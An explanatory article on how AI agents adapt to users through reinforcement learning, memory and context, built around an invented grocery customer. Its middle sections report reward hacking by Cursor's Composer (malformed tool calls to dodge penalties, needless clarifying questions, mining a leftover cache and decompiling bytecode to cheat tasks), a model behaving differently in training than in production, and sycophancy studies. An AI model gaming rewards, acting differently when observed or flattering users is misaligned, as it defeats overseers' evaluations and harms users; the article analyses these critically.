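# How AI agents adapt to changing human needs through reinforcement learning and context, and how that adaptation can drift

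## What it means for an agent to adapt to a person

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as searching, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. An agent adapts to a person when its actions come to depend on facts about that person, so two people who type the same request can get different results, and the same person can get a different result in June than in January. Older software also adapted, but in narrow ways such as reordering a menu. A language-model agent can adjust almost anything it does, which makes it harder to tell what it has adjusted to.

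Maya is an invented customer whose shopping assistant orders her groceries every week. One Friday she has guests coming to dinner. She has also gone off coffee, which she used to drink every morning, and she has an undiagnosed intolerance to gluten, a protein in wheat.

The dinner changes only Maya's situation, and by Sunday she will shop as before. The coffee is a change in Maya herself, and it will probably last. The assistant could learn about either one from her calendar or by asking her. It won't learn about the gluten intolerance by asking, because Maya doesn't know about it.

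Her ignorance is common. In *Population-based screening for celiac disease*, Kvamme, Sørbye and colleagues (2022) tested blood from 12,190 adults in Tromsø, Norway, for signs of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that inflames the small intestine. They estimated that 1.47% of adults had the disease and that 75% of those had no diagnosis. Biopsies confirmed 84 new cases, and the researchers estimated another 50 among people who tested positive but never had a biopsy. They concluded that most adult patients seem to take their symptoms for their normal state. On a gluten-free diet, 76% of the newly diagnosed reported less abdominal discomfort and 58% reported more energy, though the study had no comparison group, so some of that may be expectation. The assistant could not settle the matter from a log of Maya's stomach aches, because even the gut complaints considered typical of the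 disease predict a diagnosis poorly, according to *Clinical, Serologic, and Histologic Characteristics in Screen-Detected and Clinically Diagnosed Celiac Disease*.

### Need, preference, feedback and intended goal

A need is whatever would serve a person's interests, whether or not the person knows it or asks for it. Maya, for example, needs food without gluten. A preference is what a person would choose or endorse at a given time. Right now, Maya would choose ordinary bread and no coffee.

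Feedback is any reaction the agent can learn from. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose users could send it messages, edit its work, change its plan, or mark its output as passing or failing a list of criteria. Silence also counts if the developer treats it as approval, for example when a user doesn't cancel an order.

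The intended goal is what the user or developer wants the agent to achieve. It is easy to confuse with the signal the developer uses to train or score the agent. For example, a developer who wants satisfied customers may count the items customers keep. That count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal.

These distinctions have a longer history in philosophy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. Maya's revealed preference is for bread. If she saw the result of a blood test, her informed preference would probably be for something else, in line with her need.

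Gabriel argues against relying on revealed preferences partly because people sometimes choose things that harm them without knowing it. He adds that people who have had little learn to want less, so their choices may understate what they would want in better circumstances. A further, technical problem is that many different sets of motives fit the same behaviour. Buying a loaf every week could reflect a love of bread, habit, or a flatmate who makes toast. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study from 2024, makes the same point about clicks, which may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values.

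Preferences still matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats them as evidence of people's values and reasons, because people construct their preferences from both. Needs also do not always override preferences when the two conflict. An assistant that swapped Maya's bread for rice cakes on a guess about her digestion would be overstepping, even if the guess were right.

All four can conflict with one another at once. Suppose it is five o'clock on Friday, the order closes in ten minutes, and the van has room for one more item.

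- The intended goal favours adding nothing. In January Maya gave the assistant the task of keeping her weekly bill under £80, and the basket stands at £79.
- Her preference favours a £12 tart from the good bakery, made with wheat flour. If someone asked her now, with guests on the way, she would take the tart and accept the overspend.
- The feedback favours coffee. She gave it five stars every week last year and has never removed it from the basket, although the bags are now piling up in a cupboard.
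- Her need favours a dessert without gluten, which nobody has suggested.

In a sense, the budget is only an older preference. It still counts as the intended goal because Maya gave it to the assistant as its task and has not withdrawn it. A person's preferences can change a lot before she thinks to revise her instructions.

### What a language-model agent consists of

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On its own, a large language model (LLM) only takes in and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Tools connect the model to the world. One reads Maya's calendar, another searches the shop's catalogue, and a third places the order.

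The model receives a text containing its standing instructions, a description of the tools, Maya's request and perhaps some past orders. It writes a call to the calendar tool. The surrounding software runs the call and appends the result, "dinner, six people", to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next call, and this loop repeats until the model submits the basket.

A model's context is everything it receives at a given step, and the context window is the limit on how much it can receive. Even before the window is full, models recall information less accurately as the text grows, which Anthropic describes as "context rot". Agents therefore often keep notes outside the window and load them back when they are relevant. These notes are the agent's memory, and without them a model whose weights stay fixed starts each session with no information from the previous one.

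### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives only a number after it acts and has to discover which actions bring higher numbers, unlike in supervised learning, where someone supplies the right answer for each example.

The standard vocabulary is small. The state is how things stand at a given moment: what is in the basket, what is in the cupboard, who is coming to dinner. An action is something the agent can do, such as adding an item or asking Maya a question. The reward is the number that follows. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and for a language-model agent the policy is the model. The horizon is how many steps ahead the sum of rewards runs. In the notation used by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, training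 looks for the policy π that maximises the expected cumulative reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t the action, R the reward function and H the horizon.

Changing the horizon can reverse what counts as good behaviour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that asking Maya whether she still wants coffee irritates her, so the assistant loses 1 point this week, but it gains 1 point in every later week because the basket suits her better. Over a horizon of one week, asking scores −1, and a policy trained on that horizon will learn not to ask. Over five weeks, asking scores −1 + 4 = 3.

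Two features of this setup cause trouble later. First, part of the state is hidden. Maya's intolerance and the contents of her cupboard are both part of the state, but the assistant observes neither directly, so it has to act on the history of what it has seen. Second, the developer chooses R. Developers have no formula for Maya's welfare, so they will write one for something countable, such as items kept. Training then raises that count, and whether Maya is better off depends on how closely the count tracks her welfare.

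### Two routes: new weights or new context

Researchers write the policy of a language-model agent as π_θ(a | c), the probability of action a given context c, for a model with weights θ. Experience can change this policy through θ or c. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) describe the developer's choice as changing θ by further training or leaving the model fixed and changing c. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, call the weights slow and the text in the context fast.

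| | New context | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works at the next step, with no training | Needs examples and a training run |
| Persistence | Lasts while the text stays in the window or memory reloads it | Lasts until someone trains or replaces the weights |
| Whom it affects | Whoever's context contains the text | Everyone served by those weights, or one person if the change sits in a separate add-on |
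| Undoing it | Edit or delete the text | Restore an earlier copy or reset the add-on |

"Dinner for six tonight" belongs in the context, because training a model on it would be slow and the information would be out of date by Saturday. Maya's coffee preference could be stored either as a line in memory or as a lasting adjustment to weights reserved for her. Neither method helps with the gluten, because both rely on information the agent has already received.

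The add-on in the table is usually an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay unchanged. Wang and colleagues used adapters in a study of 30 people, who each did 20 tasks in either writing or visual work. Ten people worked with an agent that adapted through notes, ten with one that adapted through weights, and ten with one that did not adapt. The study measured how well the agent's first attempt at a task, before any feedback on it, met the criteria that the person ended up applying. Success rose by 4.5–12.9% with notes and by 4.5–20.9% with weights, but five people per method in each kind of work are too few to show which method is better. The criteria came from what people asked for during the sessions, so the gains show that the agents got better at meeting people's preferences.

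Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a larger comparison without people. They gave one model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time when it could not adapt. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised this to up to 49.4%, while the better of two ways of training the weights raised it to 37.0%. Combining context and training reached 51.6%, a small gain over context alone given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

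As a side effect of having records of past attempts, agents on the database tasks increasingly submitted answers without running a single query to test them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Similarly, an assistant with a long file on Maya's kitchen might stop checking the cupboard and miss that she had gone off coffee.

The routes differ most in how a change can be undone. Maya can read a note that says "drinks coffee daily" and delete it, as Wang and colleagues let their users do. She cannot read an adapter, though a developer can discard one. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) describes a system that stores what it takes from a conversation in a reserved portion of the weights and resets that portion when the conversation ends. But a reset erases everything learned there, both useful and mistaken.

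Training a model on a new task after an old one may not work either. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then tried to teach it a fact-checking task. Accuracy on the new task fell to roughly 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. When they put part of the mathematics training into improved prompts instead of the weights, the model learned the second task about as well as a model without the earlier training. The damage was much milder when the first subject was physics (19.9% accuracy against 24.2%), so weight training risks this collapse but does not always cause it.

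### A person who changes and an agent that drifts

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead model a person whose state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, changes from step to step along with the rest of the world, partly because of what the agent does. Each state of mind has its own reward function.

This lets the formalism represent preference change and goal drift separately. When Maya stops liking coffee, her state of mind changes, and so does the reward function that represents her. In goal drift, the goal Maya gave stays the same but π_θ(a | c) changes, so the agent's behaviour gradually departs from that goal, either because its weights have changed or because of what has accumulated in its context. Tiwari and colleagues use "drift" for any distance between a trained model and its starting point,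 so a model can drift far in their sense and still serve the goal it was given.

From the outside, a change in a person's needs can be very hard to tell apart from a change in the agent's behavior. Suppose a shopping assistant stops ordering coffee for Maya in March. She may have mentioned the unopened bags, and the assistant responded to that. Or the developer may score the assistant on items kept, and because coffee bags tend to arrive torn and get returned, training has produced a policy that leaves coffee out for everyone, including a Maya who still wants it. Her order history would be the same either way. If Maya instead loses her taste for coffee and it keeps arriving, she may complain that the assistant has gone wrong, even though it is doing exactly what it did last year.

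A developer can give the old and new versions of the model the same context and compare what they do. A difference would show that the change in weights had changed the behaviour. It would not show drift, because successful adaptation also changes behaviour. To identify drift, the developer needs to know what Maya wanted at the time and which of her instructions still stood, and the order history does not contain that information.

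Even Maya's own account may not show whether the assistant has adapted to her. Suppose it has put tea at the top of every list for six months, and she now sincerely prefers tea. She rates the assistant highly and would say, if asked, that it has understood her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets her agreement by shaping what she wants.

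## Learning from users' reactions by reinforcement

Maya's rating of a delivery changes the assistant's weights only if the developer trains on it. To do that, the developer turns the rating into a number, attaches it to the action she was reacting to, and runs a training step that makes that action more or less likely in similar contexts.

### One update, worked through

The usual way to take that step is a policy gradient method. It rests on a formula, which Jain sets out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), for how the average reward changes with the weights:

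$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

where J is the average reward and its gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest. The right-hand side is an average over situations and actions. A developer can therefore estimate it from a log of what the model did and how people reacted, without any formula for why they react as they do.

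Suppose Maya writes that guests are coming on Friday, and the assistant has only two possible replies. Reply A fills the basket immediately, while reply B shows her a list first. The model has one adjustable score for each reply, and both scores are currently 0. It converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so each reply has probability 0.5. The assistant happens to send B, Maya approves, and the reward is 1.

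1. Subtract a baseline, the average reward in this situation, here 0.5. The difference, called the advantage, is 0.5.
2. Find how the log-probability of B responds to each score. It rises at a rate of 0.5 with B's score and falls at a rate of 0.5 with A's.
3. Multiply by the advantage and by a learning rate of 0.4. B's score goes up by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and A's goes down by 0.1.
4. Convert the scores back. B now has probability e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.55.

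If the assistant had sent A and earned 0, the advantage would have been −0.5 and the scores would have moved in the same way. Without the baseline, sending B would have raised its probability to 0.60, and sending A would have left the scores unchanged. The baseline doesn't change how the scores move on average, but it makes individual steps less erratic. In a real model, the update changes up to billions of shared weights instead of two scores, so Maya's approval also shifts the replies that other people get in similar situations.

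As long as B earns more than A, repeating the update drives B's probability towards 1. Developers often restrain this with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. They maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible policy under that objective is

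$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

where y is a reply to the request x, r is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and B's reward is higher by 1, the optimum gives B a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.2. If the reference model gives B only a 1% chance, the same rewards take it to about 3% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 0.2. So β sets how far people's reactions can override the model's earlier habits.

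### From paid annotators to people at work

Before companies trained models on their customers' reactions, they trained them on the judgements of paid annotators. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), dates from 2017, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Then, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to raise the scores.

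Reward models commonly assume that the chance of an annotator preferring response B to response A is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is B's reward minus A's. A gap of 1 means annotators chose B 73% of the time. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, then at β = 1 the trained policy also sends B 73% of the time. At β = 0.2 it sends B 99% of the time, so users almost never see A, even though annotators preferred it in 27% of their judgements.

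A programmer's decision to accept a line of code is an attractive training signal because she has to use the code, whereas an annotator doesn't have to use the reply she rates. The programmer also produces this signal without extra effort. Cursor, a code editor, built its first training loop of this kind around Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025.

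In Jain's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward shows a suggestion when p exceeds 25% and otherwise shows nothing. The production reward was more complicated and also took account of the suggestion's size.

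The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are changes relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab loop that records a rejection if the user lets ten seconds pass or does anything other than accept the suggestion. It therefore counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer is still considering it after ten seconds.

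### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate, much harder than the computer. Even so, Cursor's Federico Cassano said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

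The company's answer was to train on production use itself, which it calls real-time RL. One cycle goes as follows.

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
2. Cursor's data pipeline collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions and distils them into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
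4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through test suites, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has got significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live, and people's reactions to it feed the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

The speed matters because the policy gradient averages over actions drawn from the policy that the developer is updating, and reactions to last month's model may concern things the current model no longer does. A developer can correct for this by weighting each old example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But this works badly on long texts because the differences compound from token to token, as Song, Chen and colleagues point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026). A new policy that makes each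 token just 1% more likely would give a 1,000-token reply a weight of about 21,000, so a handful of examples would dominate the average. Data from the current model needs no such weights. Jackson and colleagues add that their objective is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches, and that stale data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the next round of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

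Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with users of another over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, by 10.3%.

Cursor published these figures itself, without starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of a 2% change is noise. The first two measures are also similar to what the loop trains on, since the reward comes from users' responses and partly from the agent's edits. They are decent evidence that the training improved what it was meant to improve, but weaker evidence that the code got better, because an edit can stay in the code for months when nobody has found the bug in it.

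### Broken calls and needless questions

Composer works by calling tools, and some of its calls are malformed. Cursor at first discarded examples with malformed calls before training. Composer then began to make malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

The policy gradient can produce this behavior without any planning by the model, though Jackson and colleagues describe it as something the model figured out. Suppose that on a hard task the model either makes a proper attempt, which usually fails, or emits a broken call, which never enters the data. Each failed attempt makes further attempts less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, and no example in the data reverses this. On easy tasks, attempts succeed, so the same process makes broken calls rarer. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls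 in the data as negative examples.

The other hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kept edit scores 1, an undone edit scores −1, and the user would keep a risky edit 30% of the time. The edit then scores −0.4 on average and a question scores 0, so asking gets the higher reward even when the request is clear.

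Tab's reward also gives 0 when Tab makes no suggestion. This works as intended because a programmer loses little when a suggestion doesn't appear. But someone who asks Composer for an edit and gets a question instead still doesn't have the edit. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions was never penalised. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share of edits.

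The assistant that would lose a point this week by asking Maya about coffee had the opposite incentive and would learn to ask too little. In both cases, asking changed the reward by an amount that didn't depend on whether the answer was useful.

### Do real users make hacking harder to get away with?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL, since a model can exploit any weak point between data collection and the final reward. But they claim that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and will object if the model cheats, and their objections can reveal the flaw it exploited.

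Their own examples fit this poorly. Users were presumably annoyed when a task ended in a broken tool call, but the pipeline discarded those cases, so their annoyance did not affect the reward. Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate. The company did not credit a user's complaint with the discovery of either problem.

Tools that monitored training runs also helped Cursor find and diagnose two cases of cheating in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which the model has to rebuild a feature that was removed from a codebase. In one, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

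These two hacks do give Cursor's claim some support of another kind. The model could find the deleted signature only because someone had created the task by deleting it. When a customer wants a feature that has never existed, no cache contains the answer, so training on real work prevents that kind of cheating.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but in a reward hack the reward fails to capture what users want. Users can expose this failure only if they notice it and the pipeline counts their reaction. They usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, which is soon enough to catch code that doesn't run but much too soon to catch a security hole that surfaces a year later. Users also won't report behaviour they enjoy, such as the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI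 withdrew in 2025. And a model can raise its score by influencing the user instead of doing the task better.

The claim is plausible for quick and visible failures, but Cursor has so far published only two anecdotes from each kind of training. To establish the claim more generally, it would need to compare how many hacks arise in each kind and how long they last.

### Learning from what people say

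An assistant can learn more from a complaint such as "I said no nuts" than from a low rating, because the complaint identifies what was wrong with the order. Several methods from 2026 try to use the wording of such complaints. Most of them start from the observation that a language model can often fix its reply after reading a complaint, so it is already capable of the corrected behaviour. Training then has to make the model behave that way without the complaint.

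Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback in the middle improved second attempts but hardly improved first attempts. They therefore had the model answer, read a critique and answer again, then trained it to give the good second answers in response to the original request. Another version trained the model to predict the critique. On reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, both versions beat a standard method that used only scores.

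Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the second answer. Their method goes back over the reply that the model already gave and asks how likely each token would have been if the model had known what the user would say next. The training signal for token i is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

where p_i is the token's probability given the conversation up to that point, and q_i is its probability when the model has also read the user's follow-up. In one of their examples, a user asks for only YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the complaint cuts the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1. The signal for that continuation is log 0.1 − log 0.6, about −1.8, and the update makes it less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities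 barely move and the model learns almost nothing. Under idealised assumptions, summing the signal over the reply gives the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term, much the same form that the KL-penalised optimum takes at β = 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge model compares replies, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7%. When a simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, further training reversed what the model had learned. But the researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish a user's honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

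Treating a follow-up as a single lesson causes another problem. Suppose Maya asks for dinner for six under £80 and answers the proposal with "That's £86. List the vegetables first. And when does the pharmacy close?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) would split this reply into three pieces. A piece is Fix if every valid response to the original task has to satisfy it, as with the price. It is Spec if it selects among responses that were already valid, as with the order of the list. It is Null if it gives no reliable direction for improving the response, as with the pharmacy question. The system trains one adapter to build Fixes into default behaviour. A second adapter checks each draft and either leaves it alone or suggests a Spec refinement, so that Maya's preference for seeing vegetables first doesn't become a rule for everybody.

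On MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which uses the whole message, reached 49.56 in the same comparison. However, a language model plays the user in MemoryBench, and it gives unusually good feedback. Li and colleagues checked how often the first piece of feedback on a task was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable. Feedback from simulated users met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The gain on held-out requests from real conversations was correspondingly modest. Any result obtained with simulated users, including the quick adjustment to reversed preferences, probably overstates how well the method would work with real users.

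*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads records of its own past attempts, writes general lessons from them, and then trains its weights until it behaves without the notes as it would with them in context. A small model that had to discover the rules of Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes, won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with the notes in its context, and 31.1% after training. Notes from a larger model's games helped less, which matches the lesson Cursor drew about fresh data. The feedback consisted of game messages, such as that a move had hit a wall, and the rules never changed. It remains to be shown whether the approach works on complaints from people, who are vaguer than the game messages and do change.

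Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of calls, the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Cursor creates the hints itself, so they reflect its own view of good behaviour, which may not match its users'.

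### Which deployed agents learn this way

Code editors supply the clearest public examples. Besides Cursor, one example is Tencent's code-completion service, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It learns from programmers' edits rather than from scores or complaints. When the model's suggestion is wrong, the programmer usually fixes it, and the system treats the corrected code as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims that code to the length of a sensible suggestion before training. Tencent reports that the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. *Echo* treats the final code as ground truth, which is a generous assumption because the system may consider code final as soon as the programmer moves to another file.

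| System | Reaction used | Change to the weights | Account dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggestion accepted or rejected | Policy gradient, with a new round of data every 1.5–2 hours | September 2025 |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses, including to its edits | Real-time RL, with a checkpoint about every five hours | March 2026 |
| Tencent code completion | The code left after the programmer's own changes | Training towards that code | 2026 |

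It is uncertain whether Cursor's five-hour loop still runs. The May account of Composer 2.5 covers synthetic tasks and hints but not the loop, and Cursor (2026) has since announced that it became part of SpaceX in August.

Most general-purpose assistants seem to work differently. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. That is a competitor's remark from a year ago, but the academic papers from 2026 give a similar account. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that developers typically discard what users reveal in conversation. A correction to such an assistant can still reach its weights, but only in a later release, and only if the company keeps the conversation or rating and trains on it.

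Even the fast loops do not fit a model to one person. Every user of a given Composer checkpoint gets the same weights, so even a programmer who liked the clarifying questions would have seen fewer of them after the fix. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work. Weights adapted to one person exist mainly in experiments, such as the adapters that Wang and colleagues tested. If an agent remembers on Monday what Maya told it on Friday, it is almost certainly reading that from its context.

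## Using context and memory to fit the moment

Software that responds to its user's circumstances is older than language models. In 1994 Bill Schilit and Marvin Theimer introduced the term "context-aware" in a paper about sending location information to portable devices. They worked in ubiquitous computing, a field that aimed to spread small computers through the places where people live and work. In 1999 Anind Dey and Gregory Abowd listed location, identity, activity and time as the main types of context. Dey's much-cited 2001 definition is wider, covering "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an entity", where the entity may be a person, place or object.

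These systems read sensors, turned the readings into a description of the situation, and applied a rule. A phone that detected its owner sitting in a meeting room could classify her as being in a meeting and reject unimportant calls. A programmer had to choose the sensors, define a meeting, and write the rule about calls. The phone could use her location for something else only if somebody wrote another rule.

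A language-model agent needs no such rules, because its context is text and training has already enabled the model to respond in some way to almost any text. When the assistant reads "dinner, six people" in Maya's calendar, it can order more food, suggest a recipe or ask about allergies, although nobody programmed those connections. Nobody has ruled out any connections either, so a note about Maya's beliefs can affect an answer that should not depend on them.

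### What a piece of context is worth

A simple model called a contextual bandit quantifies the value of context. In each round, the agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward for that action only. The agent's choice doesn't affect the next round, so this is reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward.

Suppose 70% of users want short answers and 30% want long ones, and the reward is 1 when the length suits the user and 0 otherwise. Without context that distinguishes the two groups, a policy can only set the probability p of giving a short answer. It succeeds 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) of the time, or 0.3 + 0.4p. The best choice is p = 1, which fails the 30% of users who want long answers. Mixing short and long answers in proportion to demand (p = 0.7) is worse, with 42% failures. With context that distinguishes the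 groups, a policy can avoid all of these failures, so context can raise the success rate by up to 30 percentage points.

Real clues are less reliable. If a clue identifies each kind of user correctly 80% of the time, an agent that follows it fails 20% of the time. If the clue is right only 60% of the time, following it produces 40% failures, compared with 30% from ignoring it. When this weaker clue points to "long", the chance that the user wants a long answer is only 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), about 39%. A clue of this kind has to be right more than 70% of the time for following it to reduce failures. An agent with a large memory has many weak clues and needs some way to ignore them.

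The agent also has to learn which clues predict which preferences. It receives a reward only for the answer it gave, so if it always gives short answers, it will never learn which users would have preferred long ones. It has to try long answers occasionally, or ask users what they prefer.

### How a conversation becomes a memory

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the context holds three past orders in which Maya wrote "milk" and accepted oat milk, the model will probably choose oat milk the next time. But the orders don't include her reason for accepting it, and she may have been buying for a visiting sister.

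Keeping every order and conversation would preserve the most evidence but soon crowd the context window, so developers shorten the record. The simplest way is to use a user profile, often a paragraph about the person placed before each request. But an entry such as "prefers oat milk" leaves out the dates, the number of orders and the sister.

Memory systems automate this shortening. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems' work into extraction, retrieval and formatting, and information can be lost at each step. Suppose one of Maya's guests has coeliac disease. She tells the assistant that she will serve him spelt bread, which she believes is safe because spelt is an ancient grain. The assistant replies that spelt is a kind of wheat and contains gluten. Maya answers that he has eaten it before.

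During extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes short notes to store. Mem0, a widely used system, stores plain sentences. Zep links facts in a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period when a memory is valid. An extractor that looks for facts about the user might write "Maya serves spelt bread to her coeliac guest" and leave out the correction because the assistant made it. In one of Bensal and colleagues' tests, Mem0 returned an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, for a conversation of up to eight messages.

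Retrieval happens when Maya writes again. The system commonly converts her message and each stored note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to the message's. The model never sees a note that the search misses. The search also returns notes that don't help, because similar wording is a poor guide to relevance. If Maya asks why bread goes stale, the spelt note will probably come back. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned many notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed before.

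Formatting then places the notes in the context, for example as a bulleted list. The list may not show who made a claim, how sure they were or whether anyone objected. A month later, the model reads the spelt note as a fact about Maya's household and may well order the bread again.

Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. After adjustment for length, retrieved notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the result fits their finding that models use notes they should ignore.

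### Agreement with a known user

Ordering the spelt bread would be sycophantic, because the assistant would be going along with Maya's belief at the expense of her guest's health. Training on people's ratings can also make a model sycophantic. The following experiments change only the context, not the model's weights.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026; not the Jain who described Cursor Tab) used real conversations from 38 American students. For two weeks, the students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

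The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model condensed from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
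| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

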